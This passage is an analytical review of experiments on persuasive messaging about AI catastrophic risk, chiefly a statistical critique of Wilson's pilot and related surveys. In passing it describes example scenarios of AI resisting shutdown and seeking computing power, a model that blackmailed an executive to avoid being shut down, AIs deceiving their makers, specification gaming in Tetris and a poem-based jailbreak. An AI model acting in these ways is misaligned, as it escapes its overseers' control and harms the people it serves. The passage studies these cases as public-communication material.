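The first text reports what experts think. It cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in large AI projects, and a survey of 2,700 AI researchers, most of whom saw at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or another catastrophe.

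Another text argues that AI systems take their goals literally. It describes a program that learned to pause Tetris forever just before losing. The reader then imagines an AI that has to design a nuclear power plant. The AI tries to get more computing power and to avoid being switched off, because both would help it finish the design.

A third text uses an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child, and some want the company for themselves. The child can't tell them apart in an interview, and developers may have the same problem with an AI smarter than they are.

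The gradual story is a shortened version of Karnofsky's and keeps the argument between two people about releasing a more powerful model. Wilson's version opens with real incidents, such as a chatbot that refused to explain how to hotwire a car and then explained it in a poem. By the end, nobody can switch the AIs off without falling behind rivals who still use them.

Wilson first tried the texts on 20 friends and relatives, five for each text. He then paid $125.71 to recruit 80 Americans, 20 for each text, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each person read one text, then answered one question about whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, "such as loss of control or human extinction", and another about whether it had affected their views on federal regulation of the AI industry. For each question, people could choose "less",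 "no change", "slightly more", "moderately more" or "much more", which Wilson scored as −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Text | Average time (min:sec) | Average shift in concern | Average shift in support for regulation | More concerned | More supportive of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert views | 1:37 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 80% | 72% |
| Literal goals | 3:05 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 72% | 76% |
| Eight-year-old | 3:11 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 80% | 76% |
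| Gradual story | 4:11 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 84% | 96% |
| All four | 3:01 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 79% | 80% |

The times include answering the questions and entering payment details, so people spent less than this on the reading itself.

The gradual story raised concern the most, mainly because its readers chose stronger answers. It made only slightly more people concerned than the expert text did, but 36 percent of its readers were "much more concerned", compared with 24 percent for the expert text, 16 percent for literal goals and 8 percent for the eight-year-old. Of its 25 readers, 24 became more supportive of regulation.

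Wilson's post contains two small errors. He writes that 81 percent of participants became more supportive of regulation, but his breakdown of 21, 27 and 32 percent adds up to 80, the figure he gives elsewhere. He also says each group had 20 people, but his results fit groups of 25. Every percentage he reports for a single text is a multiple of four, as it would be with 25 people, and groups of that size reproduce all his averages and test results exactly. The results therefore include the friends and relatives.

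### Could chance explain the gradual story's lead?

The groups' averages would differ even if all four texts were equally persuasive, because each group contains different people. Wilson used a standard test, a one-way analysis of variance, to check whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain. The test produces a number called F, which averages about 1 when the texts are equally persuasive and tends to be larger when they aren't.

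For concern, the test of differences between the four texts gave F = 1.67 (p = .179). Four equally persuasive texts would produce differences at least this large about 18 percent of the time. For regulation, F was 0.99 (p = .400), almost exactly the average value expected from chance alone. Wilson accepts that neither result is statistically significant and calls the gradual story's lead preliminary.

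He goes wrong in interpreting another number, Cohen's f. This is an effect size for comparing several groups, and for concern it was 0.228:

$$f = \frac{\text{spread of the four averages}}{\text{spread of answers within the groups}} \approx \frac{0.24}{1.05} \approx 0.228$$

The statistic f measures how much the texts differed from each other in their effect on concern, so it doesn't support Wilson's interpretation that reading them had a moderate impact. If every text had raised every reader's concern by two points, f would be zero despite the large effect of reading. It could also be large when reading had no effect on average, for example if two texts had raised concern and two had lowered it by the same amount.

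The rest of the arithmetic here isn't in Wilson's post, but it follows from the percentages he published. The largest gap in concern, between the gradual story and literal goals, is 0.64 points. Tested alone, this gap has a p-value of about .047, just under the usual .05 limit, and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 1.27 points. But four texts make six pairs, and even if all the texts were equally persuasive, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one pair would have a p-value below .05. A simple correction divides the limit by six, to about .008, and the gap's p-value is well above that. Wilson ran a different correction and also found no significant difference between any two texts.

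For a campaigner choosing between the two best texts, comparing the gradual story with the expert text would be more useful. They differed by only 0.36 points on concern (p ≈ .25).

The strongest evidence for the gradual story is that 24 of its 25 readers became more supportive of regulation, compared with 56 of the 75 people who read the other texts (p ≈ .02). But nobody planned this comparison in advance. Someone who already knows which text did best can try averages, percentages and different groupings until one looks convincing, so the result justifies little more than running another experiment.

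The pilot was too small for its lack of a significant result to show that the texts work equally well. If the true f for concern were 0.228, a study would need about 210 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The true f is probably lower, because chance differences between groups inflate f in small samples. A standard correction reduces it to roughly 0.14, and a study would then need about 540 participants for the same chance of detecting it. A study with 100 participants would have less than a one-in-five chance. At the price Wilson paid on Prolific, about $1.57 per person, 540 participants would cost around $850.

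### What else was different about the story?

Even if a larger study found the same lead, it wouldn't show that people respond better to a slow loss of control than to a sudden one, because none of Wilson's texts described a sudden takeover.

The expert text, one of the comparison texts, is also partly gradual. It includes a warning that the danger may lie in "a series of incremental harms that worsen over time" and compares AI to climate change. It came second on concern, so the two texts that mention slow harm took the top two places, which fits the idea that gradualness persuades people. However, the expert text came last on regulation, and the authority of the famous names attached to it could explain its result on concern equally well.

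The gradual story was the only text that followed events through several stages of an imagined future. Wilson's eight-year-old appears in a story of sorts, but that text soon turns to explaining what each applicant stands for. Readers may therefore have responded to the narrative form rather than the gradual pace, and a story about an AI that takes over in a weekend might have done as well or better.

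Length is another possible explanation, since the gradual story has roughly three times as many words as the expert text and its readers spent the most time on it. But reading time can't explain the whole ranking, because the expert text took just over a minute and a half to read and still raised concern more than two texts that took twice as long. Length also matters in practice, because a campaigner who has someone's attention for 90 seconds can't use a four-minute story.

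The story's content may have affected the answers on regulation more directly. One of the two people arguing in it proposes regulating all AI companies "so they all move slowly and safely", but this doesn't happen and the story ends in disaster. The literal-goals and eight-year-old texts don't mention regulation, and the expert text mentions only a call for a pause. Readers of the gradual story had therefore just seen a short case for the policy Wilson then asked them about, and any text with such a passage might have increased support for regulation.

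The story isn't a pure example of gradual loss of control either, because its AIs work against people, and robots may even seize a country's military equipment. A reader alarmed by the robots would still count towards the gradual story's score. The account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which no AI needs to plot against anyone, could have had a quite different effect.

The groups may also have differed before they read anything. Wilson writes that he assigned people at random, but he set up four separate online forms and doesn't explain how he divided people between them. If he opened the forms at different times of day, for example, each could have attracted a different kind of person. With 25 readers per text, chance could also have put a few more people who were already worried in one group.

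The friends and relatives made up a fifth of each group. They knew what Wilson hoped to find, and some may have wanted to please him. If all five in a group answered one point higher than strangers would have, the average for their text rose by 0.2 points. Wilson assigned the same number of friends and relatives to each text, so any such bias probably affected the overall figures more than the ranking.

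### Can people tell that they have changed their minds?

Wilson considers it definitive that a few minutes of reading can increase people's concern about AI, because 79 percent of participants reported being more concerned. Short texts may well have this effect, but the pilot doesn't establish it because it had no control group and didn't measure participants' views before the reading.

The answer options make the result look stronger than it is. People had three ways to report more concern and one to report less. If they had picked answers at random, they would have scored 1.0 on average, and 60 percent would have appeared to become more concerned. The pilot's averages of 1.50 and 1.70 are higher than that, so participants weren't guessing, but 1.0 is a better baseline for judging them than zero.

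A more serious problem is that people often answer a different question from the one they were asked, which psychologists call response substitution. In this case, people asked how their opinion has changed report what it is instead. Graham and Coppock (2021) give an example in *Asking About Attitude Change*. After the Senate candidate Roy Moore was accused of sexual misconduct in 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 percent replied "more likely". They probably meant that they supported him anyway, not that the allegations had improved their opinion of him.

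To test this, Graham and Coppock told people about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When they asked one group whether the accusation changed their support, 87 percent of Democrats said it made them less likely to vote for him, while most Republicans said it had no effect. Other participants, chosen at random, read about Cornish with or without the accusation and rated how likely they were to support him. Their ratings showed the opposite pattern. The accusation reduced support among Republicans by about two points on a seven-point scale but made almost no difference among Democrats, who presumably wouldn't have voted for him anyway.

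Graham and Coppock repeated the comparison with ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans. In 12 of the 20 cases, the direct question suggested a change in the opposite direction from the experiment's result. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects some details of the study but confirms this count.

The problem also affects questions about worry. In a test described in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39 percent of people said they had become more concerned about COVID-19 after a new variant emerged. When others rated their current concern and then estimated what it would have been without the variant, only 17 percent rated their current concern higher. The test had no control group to show the true change, but it suggests that question wording alone can more than double the apparent effect.

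In the pilot, someone who had worried about AI for years could have ticked "much more concerned" just to show how worried they already were. Quinnipiac's polling found that many Americans were already worried in 2025, so the 79 percent probably includes people whose views hadn't changed, and there is no way to tell how many.

Response substitution is less of a problem for the comparison between texts. Suppose everyone in the pilot reported how concerned they were after reading, instead of how much their concern had changed. If the groups had started out equally worried, the text with the highest average would still be the one that left its readers most worried. The gradual story's lead could then be real, even though the 79 percent wouldn't measure change. But groups of 25 may not have started out equally worried, and Wilson has no answers from before the reading to check this.

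SurveyMonkey's second group was asked a better question, in what Graham and Coppock call the counterfactual format. People give their opinion, then estimate what it would have been without the new information. In Graham and Coppock's 20 cases, this format got the direction of the effect wrong only three times. *Counterfactual format*, a guide for pollsters, recommends that they stop asking people how their views have changed. But people can still misjudge what they would otherwise have thought. Graham and Coppock prefer an ordinary experiment with a control group when researchers can decide who sees the information, as anyone testing a story about AI can.

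### How could an experiment isolate gradualness?

To find out whether a gradual loss of control is more persuasive than a sudden one, researchers would have to change only the speed. They would also need to separate the effect of speed from that of the story form, since Wilson's gradual text was the only one to present a gradual loss of control as a story. They could do both with four texts, a gradual and a sudden version of one story and of one argument.

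| | Slow loss of control | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A finance ministry hands its work to AI over 15 years. In 2045, the minister gives an order and nothing happens. | The ministry does its own work until AI systems take over in one week. In 2045, the minister gives an order and nothing happens. |
| Argument | Reasons to expect that governments will hand over control step by step and have none left by 2045 | Reasons to expect that AI could seize control of governments within a week in 2045 |

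All four texts would be the same length and end in the same way. If one ended in extinction and another with a minister whom nobody obeys, readers might only be responding to the worse ending. The dates would also have to match, because people may worry more about a danger that is due soon, however long it takes to unfold. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who varied the predicted arrival of transformative AI between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but hardly changed their views on policy. The experiment did not test how gradually the change would happen.

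The AI's behaviour is harder to match. Sudden takeover stories usually need an AI that hides its plans, but many gradual ones don't. If only the sudden version had a deceptive AI, the experiment would partly test how people respond to deception. Researchers could include a deceptive AI in all four texts and run another experiment to test the gradual story without one.

One text of each kind wouldn't be enough, because a badly written sudden story could do worse than a well-written gradual one. Wilson suggested that future studies use several texts for each argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested three messages of similar length on each of six themes, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Testing only that message would have given a misleading picture of the theme.

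People in the control group should also read something, preferably about AI but not about catastrophe. In Field's survey of AI experts, some read warnings about AI while others read a magazine article about a way to block malicious uses. If the control group read nothing, an effect might come simply from spending four minutes thinking about AI.

Researchers should measure opinions before and after the reading. Lumley (2022), a statistician, points out that asking the same question at different times reveals change much better than asking people whether they have changed. But if the two sets of questions are asked within a few minutes of each other, people may remember their first answers and try to be consistent. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reduces this problem by using different statements about losing control to AI before and after the reading,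 although the two sets then have to be equally easy to agree with. Researchers can also ask the first questions a week earlier, in what looks like an unrelated survey.

The questions should cover belief, concern and policy separately. The policy questions should include laws suited to each danger, such as limits on what a ministry can delegate and a halt to the training of more powerful AI. Otherwise, a gradual story could appear to fail because it had persuaded people to support a law that wasn't on the list. To measure action, researchers could let participants donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. They should contact everyone again about a month later, since an effect that disappears by then would be of little use to a campaign.

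The number of participants needed depends on which difference researchers want to detect. If the slow texts have a slightly larger effect than the sudden ones, by 0.2 standard deviations, about 200 people per text, or 800 in total, would be enough to detect it, because everyone who reads a slow text can be compared with everyone who reads a sudden one. Testing whether slowness helps stories 0.2 standard deviations more than it helps arguments would take about four times as many. With a control group of the same size as the others, that comes to nearly 4,000 people, or about $6,000 at Wilson's price, excluding any follow-up. Measuring opinions beforehand could roughly halve the number if people's earlier answers predict their later ones well.

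Researchers would also have to name their main comparison in advance, so that nobody could search for a favourable one later. If the slow texts were more persuasive than the sudden ones, both as stories and as arguments, gradualness would be a good explanation. If both stories were more persuasive than both arguments and speed made no difference, the pilot's result would probably reflect the story form. If all four texts outperformed the control by about the same amount, campaigners could choose the version they believe without losing any persuasive effect.

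### Has anyone tested this since?

Wilson had planned larger studies, but he said in a reply under his post that he no longer intended to run a follow-up. He had started teaching in-person AI workshops for people without a technical background. A reader had pointed him to Mikhail Samin's message-testing project, and Wilson hoped to work with Samin.

Samin's organisation, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, tests its messages as advertisements on Reddit. Between 3 and 5 percent of people who see the ads click on them, at about 10 cents per click. Around 75 percent of the votes on the ads are positive, which is unusual for advertising on the site. These figures show that people will look at material about extinction from AI, but not whether it persuades them, and the organisation says it doesn't know how far most people change their minds. Reddit also chooses who sees each ad, so two ads may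 reach different kinds of people. The results Samin has published don't compare slow and sudden scenarios. The project had raised about $23,000, less than half of what he thought he needed.

Larger and more recent studies also don't compare a gradual story with a sudden one. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose between 18 short messages, and existential risk was one of the themes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It measured opinions before and after the talk, which Wilson didn't do, but everyone heard the same talk, and people who go to a talk about AI risk aren't typical of the public.

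The nearest thing to a later test of a gradual message comes from the research firm Engagious, which ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservatives and liberals, who reacted to scripts about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the best script began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then introduced catastrophe. Like Karnofsky's story, this script leads the listener towards the danger in steps. But it only introduces its topics gradually, and the catastrophe at the end could still be sudden.

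Engagious reported that an account of the break-in made a large difference. In July, the script had relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with the break-in, which most people hadn't heard of, and they stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as scaremongering. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and it had no control group. Wilson's gradual story also opened with real incidents, which may have contributed to its lead. But the literal-goals text used two of the same incidents and still came last on concern, which suggests that real examples alone weren't enough.

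## Which messages about AI risk have moved people in other experiments?

Researchers and campaigners have tested dozens of other messages about AI risk, on groups ranging from 89 people at a lecture to more than 10,000 online. Reading or hearing about AI risk usually makes people a little more worried. When they compare dangers, people care more about harms they can easily picture, such as losing a job, than about human extinction. None of these experiments compared a slow loss of control with a sudden one. The greater concern about familiar harms may favor gradual stories, which often begin with them, but some of the other results count against stories about slow dangers.

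### How far can one message move people?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, ran an early test in 2016. He asked about 3,000 people to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, discussed whether we live in a computer simulation. He reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on Slate Star Codex, that concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. People who read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than people who read the placebo, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

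Most of these people already knew the subject. Alexander recruited them on his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate. His call for participants, *AI Persuasion Experiment*, had especially invited anyone who thought AI risk was stupid. One commenter suspected that some readers had given higher answers out of politeness to a writer they liked. More than a third of the participants didn't return for the follow-up. The experiment is mainly of historical interest because it took place six years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used anything they would call AI.

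*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested strangers instead, mainly to learn whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little effect. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single sitting, the study gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of seven to eight pages. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report on a simulation in which an AI model blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. The overview describes AIs that seek power and deceive their makers. None of the extracts tells a story in which institutions hand over control step by step.

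The 97 Americans in the analysis had no background in computer science. After reading, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. But they also agreed slightly less with statements about humans losing control to AI (by 0.14 points), which the researchers treat as inconclusive.

Agreement probably fell because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Another 718 people answered the same two sets of questions but read neutral explanations of AI in between. Their agreement fell much further, by about 0.35 points after reading about language models and 0.72 after reading about recommendation systems.

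Compared with these neutral groups, the Doomsday readers' belief in loss of control seems to have risen by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The researchers didn't make this comparison, but it follows from their published averages, and they assigned people to the packets at random. The lower figure is less certain, because 97 people is a small group and chance could account for part of it.

A live event produced a clearer shift, though the evidence for it is weaker. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that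 AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and six lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Alexander had seen only a hint of this pattern ten years earlier. Concern rose by 0.8 points among his less informed readers and by half a point overall, and he didn't consider the two very different.

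The Harvard study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from sitting in a room with a speaker who clearly hoped for higher numbers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study. Still, the book tells one of the best-known stories of a sudden AI takeover, and this audience moved towards its conclusion. Those nine people are some evidence against the claim that newcomers can't take the case for a sudden takeover seriously.

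### Which arguments did best?

Alexander had hoped to find out which of the four AI essays worked best, but the differences between them weren't significant. Three of the titles mention superintelligence or Bostrom, so the essays probably didn't present very different pictures of the danger. Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of them, pointed out that his was about a fifth as long as the others and did only slightly worse at first. That is some evidence against the idea that Wilson's gradual story ranked first in his pilot simply because it was long. But Cantor's essay lost more of its effect over the following month, which Alexander put down to chance.

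In 2024, the research group AI Impacts tried much shorter arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 participants. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate. One of the eleven was a control, which was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

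In the largest poll, the real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, from about 24 percent. About 20 percent of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time.

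The three arguments that raised estimates most were "human non-alignment", "catastrophic tools" and "speed". AI Impacts describes them as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as the comparison of AI to a second species, came next. At first sight, this result favors gradual stories without a plotting AI.

We can't infer much from the labels about whether gradual stories persuade better than fast ones. A catastrophic tool could be a weapon that kills millions in a day, and an argument about speed sounds closer to a fast story than to a slow one. "Multiagent dynamics", which brings to mind the competing firms in Critch's production web, was among the worst performers. Only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, so another poll could easily produce a different order.

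People's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds. The music argument ranked third from bottom at raising risk estimates but third from top when people rated how compelling the arguments were. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero.

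The argument from expert opinion did worst, although Wilson's expert text had ranked second at raising concern. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested that this was because the argument gave 5 percent as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, and someone who had just answered 24 percent might lower their estimate after reading it. Wilson's text also mentioned a 5 percent chance, but he asked people how worried they were, so they had no estimate to lower. The same text could therefore increase people's worry and lower their probability estimates.

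### What happens when people hear the other side?

In AI Impacts' first poll, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of two later polls, including the largest, and estimates in those polls rose on average.

If arguments with counterarguments had no effect either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The comparison between polls is less reliable because AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. The result is still plausible, and it matters because people rarely hear a warning without an objection to it.

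At Harvard, Kestin also put objections to Soares, asking, for example, whether AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would have. Estimates still went up. One difference is that Soares could answer the objections, whereas the AI Impacts poll gave no replies to its counterarguments. Another commenter on that post proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether this would cancel its effect. The two audiences were too different for the Harvard result to show whether replies do this, but a campaigner would be wise to test a gradual story together with the most likely objection and a reply.

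### Do people care more about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

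In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, texts about existential threats made participants in the United States and Britain more afraid of those threats, but they remained alert to present problems. Throughout, they worried much more about problems such as bias and job losses than about a future catastrophe.

This is good evidence that someone can warn about catastrophe without making people care less about present harms such as biased hiring software. It doesn't show that messages about present harms persuade people more than warnings about catastrophe do. Suppose one headline raises worry about job losses from 80 to 81 out of 100, and another raises worry about extinction from 40 to 46. The extinction headline would have raised worry six times as much, even though people remained more worried about job losses.

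Trippenbach and colleagues went further and argued that campaigners should lead with present harms. They tested 18 messages about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 random sets of four messages, so they typically saw each message about three times. In each set, they picked the most and least compelling message. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative.

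Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also did well and had the most consistent scores, so a campaign on that theme would depend less on exact wording. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Making people choose among messages is a good way to learn their priorities, but it can't show whether any message changed a mind, because someone alarmed by all 18 must still call some of them the least compelling. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead more people to retrain than to write to Congress.

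The researchers also had a stake in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper starts from the premise that the public needs mobilising and ends by recommending campaigns about everyday harms. The researchers are open about this aim, and it doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to want the same result from someone with less of a stake. Ideally, the new survey would be run after the break-ins of summer 2026, since this one dates from October 2025.

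Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will eventually lead to rules that also cover catastrophes. For instance, if anger about chatbots and suicide led to compulsory testing and independent audits, regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could instead achieve only age limits for chatbots. Karnofsky has a similar worry, that people who have heard only about the simpler risks will relax too soon.

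### Why might extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why existential risk scored low. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they took these ideas from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

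If they do apply, a gradual story might avoid all three problems. Nobody has to die in the Hammer Co. story, which doesn't depend on a steep curve and starts in a workplace like the listener's own. But the researchers also attribute the low score to existential threats being "diffuse or long-term". A slow loss of control is especially diffuse and long-term, so their explanation also gives a reason to doubt that gradual stories would do better.

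A more direct clue comes from their focus groups, where one segment of the public, mostly educated professionals who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs, connected AI to "a wider narrative of loss of control". The researchers quote people from this group complaining about capitalism and about rich technologists who care only about money. These people, like the voters who readily agreed with a campaigner that "we could lose control over it", may not have meant losing control to AI.

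In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that personalised stories made two distant risks feel closer but strongly changed policy views on only one. Making a danger feel personal may therefore not be enough to change policy views much.

### Does it help if the danger is further away?

Of these researchers, Menon and Zhang came closest to varying time, by testing different forecast dates. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Each of three groups read a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) for when experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, and a fourth group read no date. Taken together, the three forecasts modestly increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they hardly changed support for retraining or a universal basic income.

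UC Merced's account is inconsistent about which date had the most effect. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but also that only the 2060 forecast increased that worry significantly. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, setting the ending of a gradual story sooner to make it more urgent could also make it less believable.

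If the 2060 forecast differed significantly from the control group and the 2026 forecast didn't, that doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worked better. The two effects might be almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below. With about 610 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference between two dates if that difference was smaller than about 0.11 standard deviations.

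The forecasts were also about jobs, and they differed in when change would come rather than how fast it would happen. Even a clear result wouldn't have shown how people respond to the idea of slowly losing control of a government.

Before reading, participants in Alexander's 2016 study rated the likelihood that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years at 7.3 out of 10, but the likelihood that it would do so within a year at only 4.8. Alexander called fast takeoff one of the weak links in the case for worrying about AI and pointed out that the case doesn't depend on it. Advocates of gradual stories make the same point about the intelligence explosion.

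But anything that happens within one year also happens within 30, so the longer period had to be at least as likely. Someone certain that any takeoff would be fast could give the same pair of answers if they doubted that it would start right away, so the gap doesn't show that people find a slow takeoff more believable. The essays raised the one-year rating to 5.2 and left the 30-year rating unchanged, so on this measure they made only a fast takeoff more believable.

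### Do these results favour slow, familiar dangers?

People in these experiments worry more about familiar dangers, at least when they rank their worries. Hoes and Gilardi found this with experiments and Trippenbach and colleagues with forced choices, for different purposes. The evidence that slow dangers have an advantage is much weaker. Gradual stories usually involve dangers that are both familiar and slow, but a danger can be one without the other. A chatbot harming a child is a familiar danger that can happen within a week, while a slow change in who advises the finance ministry is unfamiliar to nearly everyone.

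The best hint that gradual stories are more persuasive comes from the study with the Doomsday packet, though the researchers weren't looking for it. Every group, including the one that had just read about rogue AI, agreed more with the first set of statements about control than with the second. The first set included growing reliance on AI and increasing difficulty in overriding it, which are early stages of a gradual story. The second included being unable to turn AI off, which could be the end of a gradual story or a sudden one. People may accept the beginning of a gradual story quite readily but still resist its ending. However, everyone answered the second set after reading something, and the statements differed in severity as well as pace.

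The table lists what each group of researchers changed between participants, and what they compared it with.

| Study | What differed between messages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Which essay on AI risk people read | An essay on another subject |
| AI Impacts | The argument and, between polls, whether counterarguments followed | An argument about music |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Headlines on the other subjects |
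| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes | Other messages in the same set |
| UC Merced | Date when AI could replace workers | No date |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | Human or neutral wording, plus a packet on AI dangers | For the packet, the same readers' earlier answers |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Nothing, as everyone heard the same talk | The same people's earlier answers |

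None of these researchers set out to vary how quickly humans lose control. Alexander and AI Impacts wanted to know which existing arguments worked. Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for a campaign theme, and Menon and Zhang studied how people think about the near and distant future.

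The usual division between present harms and existential risk also leaves no obvious place for a gradual story. A headline about Hammer Co. replacing its staff would count as a present harm, while one about a minister whose orders no longer have any effect would count as an existential risk. Researchers who used these categories would have to test each half of the story separately, and would miss how a society gets from the first headline to the second, which is the part a gradual story has to make convincing.

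## Does the story form help, and does it help that the danger is slow?

Wilson's gradual text was a story about a slow danger. The story form could have made it more persuasive while the slowness made it less so, or the reverse. Researchers have studied the two features separately, though mostly with subjects other than losing control to AI. Their results suggest that a story helps a little, at least when it shows a victim of the danger. Slowness seems more likely to make people less alarmed, but the evidence is indirect.

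### One victim or thousands?

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment comparing texts about a single victim of an AI danger with texts that used statistics to show the scale of the same danger. The dangers included biased facial recognition, deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people), harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Ward and her colleagues drafted the texts with ChatGPT and edited them to have a similar length and tone. The 1,794 participants, in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

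Concern rose after every text, but it ended up 0.06 points higher among people who had read about one victim (p = .016). That would be a small difference on the five- or seven-point scales common in such surveys. With this many participants, researchers can detect differences that would hardly matter to a campaigner.

Readers also found the texts about one victim more vivid, and Ward and her colleagues concluded that this explained the whole advantage. They had split the difference into two parts:

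$$0.06 \text{ (whole difference)} = 0.04 \text{ (through vividness)} + 0.02 \text{ (everything else)}$$

The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. But its margin of error is about 0.06, as large as the whole difference, so something besides vividness may have mattered too. The researchers also couldn't decide at random who would find a text vivid, and people who are already alarmed may call a text vivid for that reason. (A chart caption in the team's online summary calls the texts about one victim less vivid, which contradicts both the summary's main text and this calculation.)

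Most of the texts came from news reports about harms that had already happened, but the most effective one was an invented story about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. This is encouraging for anyone writing about events that haven't happened yet. However, a nerve agent kills quickly, and its harm needs no explanation. One reader of the results doubted that they applied to AI far more capable than humans, because making such scenarios too specific seemed to backfire, as with Leplen's reaction to nanotechnology.

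The experiment compared a victim with statistics, not a story with an argument. It is therefore a reason to include a person in a story, but weaker evidence on whether to tell a story at all.

Campaigners who test drafts on a chatbot to save money could overestimate how much a victim's story would move human readers. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, reports that language models also respond more to one identifiable victim, and that alignment training and step-by-step reasoning can strengthen this tendency.

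### Stories in a legislator's inbox

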